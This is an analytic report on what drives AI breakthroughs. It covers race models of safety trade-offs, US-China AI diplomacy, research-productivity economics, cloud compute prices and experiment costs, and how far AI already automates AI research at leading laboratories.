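"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level s of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race, and e is how much teams dislike losing to one another. If μ/(ne) is more than 1, they choose complete safety (s = 1). The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so with μ = 1 and e = 1 it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If every team knows every other team's capability, the chances rise to 67% and 83%, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks.

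The model does not include how long a team takes to win. Some team always wins, and more teams or more enmity between them change how safely it wins. The model therefore gives no reason to think that racing brings a breakthrough sooner.

Later models do include speed. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes a fixed number of steps, and teams that ignore safety take them faster. If a project needs 100 steps and a team that ignores safety moves 1.5 times as fast, it finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100. But the modellers assumed that ignoring safety saves time. They also assumed that every team knows which steps to take, whereas a breakthrough often means finding a step that nobody knew about.

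*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on economists' older models of patent races, in which competitors choose how hard to work. It cites a 2026 result by Fudenberg and Koh, who studied two firms deciding how fast to advance when both could suffer the same disaster. If the risk is low, the firms can keep racing forever, but a high risk rules out racing. The pace of progress in their model depends on rivalry, though the model still concerns progress along a known path.

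In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's previous move. A government that believes it is losing might behave similarly, but a simple game between individuals is weak evidence about states.

### Talks between the rivals

Racing states also try to slow each other down. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was buying few of the Nvidia chips it could still get and was probably "many years behind" in making its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), though he had an interest in saying so.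 If the limits work, China can run fewer large experiments, which partly offsets whatever the rivalry adds to the chance of a breakthrough.

The US and Chinese governments have begun talking about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with another round due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

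Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. China's state news agency gave a broader version, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI.

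The incident channel needs more work before it can do much. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the two countries' agreement on military decisions, but none of the announced agreements limits research or the size of training runs.

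## Do more researchers produce more breakthroughs?

More researchers probably produce more breakthroughs, but ten times as many researchers won't produce ten times as many breakthroughs. Commercial and government money has helped increase the number of people working on AI since 2012, perhaps by a factor of between three and fifteen. Some of them repeat each other's work, and later gains usually take more effort than earlier ones. Economists have a simple equation for both effects, but the data on AI are too limited to show how large either one is.

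### How many people work on AI?

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so every count relies on a substitute:

| Measure | Change | Growth per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications worldwide | About 102,000 in 2013, 242,000 in 2023 | 9% | Leaves out unpublished company research |
| AI papers from the United States | About 10,000 in 2015, nearly 25,000 in 2019 | 26% | Covers one country and four years |
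| Papers submitted to NeurIPS | About 1,500 in 2012, 21,600 in 2025 | 23% | One person can submit several papers |
| Authors of deep-learning papers on computer vision | 2012 to 2022 | About 90% | Starts from almost nobody |

The worldwide count comes from Stanford University's AI Index, and the American one from VentureBeat's *Why a slow movement for machine learning could be a good thing* (2020). NeurIPS is the conference where the Toronto team published AlexNet. The author figure follows from results in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which counted the names on papers in a publications database. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that narrow counts often grow much faster than broad ones. Many of the "new" deep-learning authors were vision researchers who had changed methods.

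Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have also risen quickly. OpenAI grew from 375 employees in January 2023 to about 770 that November, including people who did no research. Contributor lists give a rough idea of the number of technical staff: OpenAI credited about 280 people in its 2023 GPT-4 report, and Google named more than 3,000 in its 2025 Gemini 2.5 report. The companies may have different rules about whom to credit, so these lists don't show that technical staff grew tenfold.

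Growth of 9% to 23% a year would mean three to fifteen times as many researchers in 2025 as in 2012. Davidson's estimate of 11% would mean about four times as many. Research effort across all subjects grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). These figures exclude AI systems, which now do some of the research.

### An equation for discovery

The usual model of discovery comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995:

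growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of a method. I is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant. The two exponents, λ (lambda) and β (beta), determine how much progress extra researchers make.

Lambda measures how much faster research progresses when more people work at the same time. If it equals 1, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. If it is 0.75, they make progress 10^0.75, or 5.6, times as fast, and if it is 0.4, only 2.5 times. A value below 1 usually means that researchers duplicate each other's work. *Position* (2024), a paper about negative results in machine learning, explains that this happens partly because researchers rarely publish failures, so other groups spend time and compute on ideas that somebody has already found not to work.

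Beta (β) describes how past progress affects later progress. If it is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep improving a technology by the same percentage every year. If it is above zero, ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, for example, the same number of researchers improve a technology half as fast, in percentage terms, once it is twice as good.

A single burst of hiring therefore raises the growth rate only temporarily, though the field keeps the gains it makes in that time. Suppose λ = 0.75, β = 1, and the number of researchers in a field increases tenfold. The technology improves 5.6 times as fast at first, but once it is 5.6 times better, the growth rate is back to where it started.

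For the technology to keep growing at a steady rate, effort has to grow as well. The top and bottom of the fraction must then rise equally fast, so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of I.

With the same exponents and 11% more researchers every year, the technology improves by about 8% a year. If each breakthrough improves it by roughly the same percentage, breakthroughs arrive at a steady rate. They become more frequent only if the research workforce grows faster than before. This favours the lower figures in the earlier table of ten-year probabilities, such as 13% rather than 84% after one past breakthrough.

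### Chips, corn and the case for harder ideas

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with progress in several industries. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This growth rate, about 35% a year, stayed nearly constant from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Each unit of effort therefore produced about an eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971.

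They measured effort by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, even though some of it went on equipment. The estimated fall in research productivity depends heavily on which companies they include. In the 2017 version of the paper, it ranges from 8-fold, when they count only the research most relevant to chips, to 352-fold, when they count only Intel and its rival AMD.

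Bloom's team set λ at 1, partly because less talented researchers earn lower wages and so count for less in their measure of research effort. With λ = 0.75, the 18-fold fall in research productivity shrinks to about 9-fold. Some of the apparent fall could therefore come from researchers duplicating each other's work rather than from ideas getting harder to find.

Even the 18-fold figure implies a low β for chips, about 0.2. Each doubling of transistor numbers took only 14% more research effort than the last, which compounded to a factor of 18 over about 21 doublings. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom's team estimated a β of about 3.1, so research effort must grow more than eightfold every time productivity doubles. Growth in the number of researchers can easily sustain AI progress if AI resembles chips, but if it resembles the whole economy, progress will slow unless effort grows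 extremely fast.

Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, shows that measured research productivity depends on the unit of progress. American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while research effort stayed roughly constant. Research therefore remained equally productive in bushels, even though percentage growth fell from 1.5% a year to 1%. Jones's equation with β = 1 describes this pattern exactly, but whether the pattern means that ideas got harder to find depends partly on the definition.

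Guzey and Rischel, whom Clancy discusses, object that most progress comes from inventing new kinds of technology, not from improving old ones. AlexNet fits their view well because it replaced methods that had almost stopped improving. But Bloom's team also found declining research productivity when they used broader measures, including years of life saved by medicine and the productivity of the whole economy. Clancy concludes that sustaining a constant percentage gain has nearly always taken more and more effort, although nobody has counted the ideas themselves.

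Erdil and colleagues raise a more basic problem with the American data. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 66 yearly observations carry about as much information as three independent ones. When they fitted Jones's equation, they couldn't rule out λ = 0, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference. That is hard to believe, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from common sense or other evidence.

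### What the estimates for AI show

In 2020 Tamay Besiroglu compared the number of authors in several areas of machine learning with progress on benchmarks, using 56 measures for computer vision alone. According to Clancy's newsletter, *What's New Under the Sun*, research effort rose steeply but progress did not visibly speed up. This could be because researchers duplicated each other's work, because new ideas became harder to find, or both. The result is hard to interpret because a benchmark score can't rise above 100%, however many people work on it.

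The later study by Erdil's team used gains in software efficiency instead. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. They measured effort by the number of trial games-based tests that volunteers' computers completed each day. Here is how the results compare with four areas where they had much less data:

| Area | λ | β | λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
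| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.52) | 0.48 (0.37 to 0.58) | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.07) |
| Computer vision | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.0) | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.1) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.7) | 1.02 (0.21 to 3.9) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.7) |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.3) | 0.65 (0.14 to 2.9) | 3.54 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.8) | 1.29 (0.25 to 5.0) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.1) |

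The brackets show 90% ranges, and the chess range comes from the published standard errors. Chess is the only area where the data alone narrow λ down much. If λ is 0.39, ten times as many tests would make progress about 2.5 times as fast. But this estimate is based on the number of tests, not researchers, and volunteers may have run more tests whenever the program was improving quickly, which would distort it.

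We can learn very little about λ from the other four rows. The range for computer vision means that ten times as many researchers could make progress anywhere from twice to a million times as fast. Erdil's team had only one long-run growth rate for each area, and they began by assuming a typical value of 1 for both exponents. The central estimates above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, but these estimates depend heavily on that starting assumption. The ratio λ/β is better known, since it depends mainly on how fast efficiency and effort grew.

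*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates of λ, taken from patents and economy-wide data, that range from 0.1 to 0.85. These look more plausible for AI than a value of 6, though patents measure something quite different from better algorithms.

Another weakness of all the estimates for machine learning is that they probably overstate researchers' productivity. Compute for experiments grew along with the number of authors, so it may explain some of the progress attributed to researchers. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) accounts for this by treating computers as a second input alongside people in AI-related jobs. That seems right, because so many of the efficiency gains since 2012 appeared only in large training runs.

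Stockfish also had a breakthrough in 2020, when its efficiency jumped after the developers added a small neural network for judging positions. Years of testing had produced steady gains, but this technique came from outside the project. Yu Nasu, a Japanese programmer, had developed it in 2018 for shogi, a relative of chess. Jumps of that size were rare in simulations that Erdil's team ran with their fitted model. Jones's equation describes the average pace of progress, but fields with the same average can differ greatly in how often they produce surprises.

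### Do large fields get stuck?

As a field grows, its researchers may pay more attention to work that is already famous. Chu and Evans (2021) tested this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, using about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already well cited, and the list of the most-cited papers changed more slowly. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%.

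Chu and Evans suggest that there are too many papers for anyone to read them all, so researchers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to the papers everyone knows. It is then hard for a strange idea to get enough attention to spread. This explanation is plausible, but citations measure attention rather than discovery, and a field could also keep citing the same papers because they are still the best ones.

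AI has so far been a partial exception. Vision researchers abandoned their main methods within a few years of AlexNet, and the transformer replaced the LSTM almost as fast. Benchmarks help explain this, because a newcomer can prove that an unfashionable method works with a better score. But benchmarks can also encourage conformity. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) connects the field's reliance on them with its concentration on deep learning. An approach that needs several years of work before it can beat the best score gets little reward in the meantime.

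Another well-known study seemed to show that discoveries of every kind were becoming less radical. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They scored each paper by looking at later work that cited either the paper or its references:

- Later work that cites only the paper counts as +1.
- Later work that cites both the paper and its references counts as −1.
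- Later work that cites only the references counts as 0.

A paper's disruptiveness can be measured by how later papers cite it and its references. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes people stop citing what came before. Each later paper counts as 1 if it cites only the new paper, −1 if it cites both the new paper and its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The average is the paper's score. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Average scores for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

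Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that errors in the data explain much of the decline. If a database is missing a paper's references, it can't show that later papers cite them too, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common among older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. When Holst's team removed papers with no recorded references, most of the decline disappeared. Park's team replied that a decline remains after they adjust for these papers.

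Because of the dispute, the study is only weak evidence about science in general, and weaker still about AI. Even in its original results, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. If that is right, the extra researchers added few breakthroughs but did not make breakthroughs less frequent.

### Small teams and large ones

The people credited with the five breakthroughs counted earlier give some support to the idea that small groups matter most:

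| Breakthrough | People credited |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 20 |
| The transformer, 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 31 |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | More than 100, about 20 of them as "foundational" contributors |

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) found a similar pattern in more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Small teams were more likely than large teams to open new directions instead of developing existing ones. The study used the same disruptiveness score as Park's team, so missing references could affect its results too.

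Author lists also leave out most of the people a breakthrough depends on. AlexNet had three authors, but nearly 50,000 people had labelled pictures for ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on, and many others had worked on GPUs and convolutional networks. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, had eight authors and built on attention, a technique that lets a network pick out the most relevant words in a text. Three researchers in another group had introduced attention for translation in 2014. A larger field gives each small team more data, tools and techniques to combine.

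More researchers can also mean more attempts at an overlooked idea. Suppose each research group has a 1% chance of trying such an idea in a given year. With ten groups, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 100 groups, it is 63%. Duplication is useful because one group may succeed where another made a mistake. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had most of AlexNet's method a year before the Toronto group did, so the field would probably have discovered the method soon even if Krizhevsky had never tried.

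This calculation assumes that the groups choose independently. If the 100 groups follow the same few leaders and make only five independent choices between them, the chance falls from 63% to 5%, which is lower than for ten independent groups. Training and jobs push researchers towards similar choices, and Klinger and colleagues found that company research covers a particularly narrow range of topics. An earlier study, *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2019), found that deep-learning research was settling into a few dominant regions after an early period in which newcomers could rise quickly.

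New researchers may also need longer before they can contribute. Bloom's team cite evidence that inventors were getting their first patent at an older age and working in larger teams, because there was more to learn. A forum post, *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, argues that the same burden is growing in AI. Some researchers think the pace of publication makes this worse. In 2020 Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that the field stop publishing papers for a year.

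Adding researchers helps most with ideas that take little compute to test. Thousands more researchers make it more likely that somebody will try such an idea, even if most of them work on the same few topics. But most researchers can't test an idea whose value appears only in a large training run, so the chance of a breakthrough of that kind depends on which ideas a few laboratories choose to try.

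## Does cheap cloud computing let more people find them?

Cheap cloud computing lets more people test ideas that show their value in small experiments, and some of those ideas have since been used in very large models. It helps much less with ideas that need a large training run, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars even on rented machines. Rental prices also rose in 2026 after falling for about two years.

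### Renting a chip by the hour

A cloud provider fills data centres with chips and rents them out over the internet. A customer chooses a chip, uploads a program and its data, and pays for the time the program runs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the largest providers. Smaller companies called neoclouds rent out little except AI chips.

Renting computing power lets someone try an idea without buying a machine that will be useless if the idea fails. It can also save time at no extra cost, since sixty chips for one hour cost the same as one chip for sixty hours.

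Cloud computing rents are usually tracked by the hourly price of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that providers began renting out in 2023. That price fell until autumn 2025. Amazon cut its rate by about 44% in June 2025, according to IntuitionLabs (2025), a consultancy, and some specialist providers charged as little as $1.49 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that providers had no chips of any type left to rent at short notice.

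By mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in completed neocloud rentals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, but the first is closer to what customers pay.

Rental prices rose more steeply for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the price tracker Ornn showing increases from January to October of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The six-year-old A100 also cost more than in January. A researcher with a fixed budget could rent about a quarter less H100 time in October than at the start of the year.

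AI companies' demand for chips explains much of the rise, and a shortage of memory chips made it worse. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Nvidia listed one of its workstation chips at $16,000 in August 2026, up from about $8,565 in March 2025. Large companies can protect themselves with long contracts, but small customers mostly can't. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that some customers had renewed multiyear rentals of older chips at up to twice the original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)).

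The shortage of computing power may be easing. In early December, brokers said AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* adds that prices for multiyear contracts had fallen sharply, although the main rental indexes were still fairly stable. Those indexes rely mostly on neoclouds, so they may not reflect changes at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

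Over longer periods, hardware gets cheaper. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, while Genewein and colleagues put it at 1.5-fold. Over the 14 years since AlexNet, those rates compound to about 40-fold and 290-fold. The rise in H100 rental prices during 2026 cancelled roughly one year of growth at the slower rate.

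### AlexNet for about a dollar

Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 can in theory perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but programs rarely keep it fully busy, so 3 × 10¹⁴ is a more realistic speed. At that speed and the October price:

- Time: 4.7 × 10¹⁷ / (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1,570 seconds, or 26 minutes
- Cost: 26/60 × $2.74 ≈ $1.19

At the median advertised rate, the cost is $1.54. The actual cost would probably be a little higher, because a network as small as AlexNet wouldn't use the chip very efficiently.

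Krizhevsky could fit about 60 training runs into his year of adjusting the network. One rented H100 would finish 60 runs in just over a day, for about $70. Sixty H100s would finish them in 26 minutes for the same price. But he couldn't have run them all at once, because he used each result to decide what to change in the next run.

Renting compute saves less money than it appears to. Krizhevsky's two gaming cards cost about $1,000. Spread over three years of continuous use, that comes to about $5 per training run, plus electricity. Rented compute is only several times cheaper per run, partly because the rent also covers power, buildings and the provider's profit. The larger gain is in speed, since each run is now about 300 times faster.

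Before AlexNet, most vision researchers didn't believe in neural networks, and few people could program GPUs as well as Krizhevsky. These obstacles did more than a lack of money for chips to stop others from building AlexNet first. Free software such as PyTorch now handles much of the programming he did by hand, and it may have brought more people into the field than cheaper chips have.

Compare this with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives

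63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

The estimated cost ranges from $130 million using the lowest figures to $1.2 billion using the highest. At the central estimate, the run cost as much as training AlexNet more than 300 million times would at today's rental prices.

### How much compute does a discovery take?

Barnett tried to measure directly how much compute it took to develop new ideas. He listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each one, he added up the compute used in the experiments described in the paper that introduced it.

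The table gives six examples. The prices are not Barnett's. They assume the same chip speed and rent as the AlexNet calculation.

| Innovation | What it does | Compute (FLOP) | Cost at late-2026 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | $23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Processes all the words of a text at once | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $100 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,600 |
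| Loss-free load balancing, 2024 | Spreads work evenly across a mixture-of-experts network | 2.8 × 10²¹ | $7,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | Balances parameters and data | 1.05 × 10²³ | $270,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10²³ | $980,000 |

Nearly every leading language model now depends on the transformer, and the published experiments behind it would cost about as much to run as a pair of shoes. Of the 27 innovations whose experiments used a significant amount of compute, half had experiments that would cost $7,000 or less.

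The other nine needed almost no training. Most compute the same result more efficiently, so researchers can check them in a short test. But the test may need many chips working together. One method for dividing a training run among chips used hardware about as fast as 485 H100s, which would cost about $1,300 an hour to rent. Renting should suit such short tests, but hundreds of closely connected chips are hard to get at short notice during a shortage.

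Barnett also asked what would have happened if a regulator had limited researchers' compute. About half of the innovations would still have been possible with the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half with eight H100 GPUs. An outsider with a modest budget faces similar limits, which suggests that outsiders had enough compute to develop roughly half of the useful ideas.

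That share is probably shrinking. The compute used in the experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the compute a dollar could buy grew by a factor of only 1.3, so the cost of developing an innovation nearly doubled each year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 would cost more than $150,000 each at late-2026 cloud rental prices. If the trend continues, a typical innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which would cost about $2.5 million at the same prices.

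Some of this growth may reflect habit, since researchers with more chips run bigger experiments whether or not they need to. Barnett points out that they would use less compute if it were scarce. But some ideas show their advantage only in large runs, so smaller experiments would have missed them.

His figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies keep secret. If a researcher has to try twenty ideas of similar cost to find a good one, the whole search still costs less than $500 for an idea as cheap as byte-pair encoding, but over $5 million for one as expensive as the Chinchilla scaling laws.

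### What laboratories spend on looking

Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, basic research, computer-generated training data and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI later estimated that the total was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

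Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar division at two Chinese companies that published accounts before selling shares:

| Company | Research and training compute, over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

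These shares are uncertain. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of most training runs, and a single MiniMax video model accounts for about 40% of that company's training total. They also measured spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can spend less on experiments because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits this theory, but Z.ai's share doesn't. If Denain and Wu are right, an outsider can copy a breakthrough for much less than it cost to find.

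All three companies relied mainly on rented compute. The cloud has therefore helped new companies reach or approach the frontier, but these companies had very rich investors. Start-ups with less money have to compete with them for the same chips. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes new brokers such as Ornn, which find short-term capacity for start-ups, though some investors stayed away because they didn't know whether the shortage would last.

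### Two cheap discoveries, one cheaper than the other

In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan started a public contest to train a small GPT as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The model must match the loss of the smallest version of GPT-2 on a fixed collection of text. The starting program took 45 minutes, which would cost about $16 at late-2026 rental prices. Within a year entrants had cut the time to under three minutes, or about $1.

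One of the early records came from Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. So a method that worked in runs costing a few dollars also worked in a run hundreds of thousands of times larger. But Moonshot had to modify it because training became unstable at larger sizes, a problem nobody could have discovered in a three-minute contest.

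DeepSeek is the more famous example of cheap progress. It reported that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which it priced at $5.6 million. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. If the final training run took the same share of spending as at the other three companies, the full cost was between $25 million and $58 million.

Five of the innovations on Barnett's list came from DeepSeek. The published experiments for these five would cost about $1.4 million in total at late-2026 rental prices, and the load-balancing method in the table accounts for only $7,000 of that. DeepSeek was frugal compared with OpenAI, but it trained V3 on about 2,000 chips and employed specialists who could keep them all working. Its innovations are therefore better evidence of what a well-run company can do than of what an outsider can do.

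### The gap between universities and companies

Universities' share of large machine learning models has fallen, even though they have many researchers and few large machines and so seem well placed to benefit from cheap cloud computing. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and picked out those in the top quarter for compute at the time. University laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone built 16 of the 23 new models with over a billion parameters, and universities working alone built one.

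Stanford's count for 2025, which put the companies' share above 90%, shows no recovery, although it selects models differently.

The difference in everyday research is smaller. In papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with company authors reported using hardware about five times as powerful as that of university teams. Many company teams had no better hardware than academics, but about 30% had more powerful hardware than the best-equipped university group.

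In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that after 2012, large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while other universities fell behind. They attribute this largely to unequal access to compute.

Cheaper cloud computing would close only part of the gap. Running thousands of chips together requires engineers who can divide the work and deal with constant hardware failures, and university groups rarely employ such engineers. Some academics also do not want to build large models, since many of the topics they study need little compute, as Besiroglu and colleagues note.

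Universities still contribute useful ideas. They produced seven of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, including byte-pair encoding and FlashAttention. Six of the seven either needed almost no training or would cost less than $2,500 today.

Governments have begun to provide compute too. In January 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. A year later the National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot. It gives selected researchers free time on government supercomputers, along with cloud credits and other help from companies. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips.

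These programmes can support many small experiments but very few large ones. Isambard-AI would need almost four years to match the chip-hours of GPT-4.5's training run. Even if the American programme had received its full $2.6 billion and spent it all on renting H100s, each year's funding would have bought slightly less than one such run, shared among researchers across the country.

### What an outsider can still find

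Outsiders can still find better components for neural networks, as long as the improvement shows up in small training runs. The Muon optimizer is one example. An outsider could also have found the transformer, since its inventors needed only eight GPUs. Outsiders may then depend on a large laboratory to show that their idea keeps working at scale, and the laboratory may get most of the credit.

Finding a better way to use an existing model can cost even less, because somebody else has already paid for the training. In 2022 a team led from the University of Tokyo added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions for a version of GPT-3, and the model's score on one test rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Two years later OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason step by step.

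This kind of research got cheaper in 2026 while training got more expensive. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents rose while the price of tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models, fell. Kress put the fall at nearly 60% between May and November. Researchers can also download free models and modify them on rented chips. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

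Outsiders could also have a success like AlexNet's in a neglected subject where the standard method has stopped improving and a good dataset exists. The experiments might cost a few hundred dollars. The hard part would be finding a method that works among those most specialists have dismissed.

Almost only large laboratories can discover what happens when a model becomes bigger than any before it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which would cost roughly $800,000 at late-2026 rental prices. A small company could now afford to repeat that run, but it would only rediscover what OpenAI had already found.

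## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI research at the laboratories that build it. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where growing help from AI probably makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, although 1.2 or 2.1 would also fit the evidence. AI helps mostly by writing code and running experiments. People still choose nearly all the research questions, and there is little public evidence that AI can open a new line of research.

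### Which parts of the work AI does

Suppose a researcher wants to improve on Muon, the rule for adjusting a network's parameters that did well in Keller Jordan's training contest. The project has five stages:

| Stage | In this project | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Decide that the rule is worth improving | Mostly people |
| Designing an experiment | Pick the model sizes and give the old rule a fair test | People, with growing help from AI |
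| Writing code | Program the new rule | Mostly AI |
| Running it | Start the training runs, watch them and fix crashes | AI does much of this |
| Judging the result | Decide whether the gain is real and will last in larger models | A program if a score settles it, otherwise mostly people |

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Alphabet said in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research, because coding is only part of the work and someone has to check the AI's code.

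OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

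In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Even an accurate share of the work wouldn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

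### AlphaEvolve, step by step

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, handles almost everything after the choice of question, provided that a computer can score the answer. It works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version from its database and sends it to Google's Gemini language models, along with some other good versions and their scores.
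3. The models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many suggestions, and a slower, stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The scoring program tests each new version, starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail cheaply.
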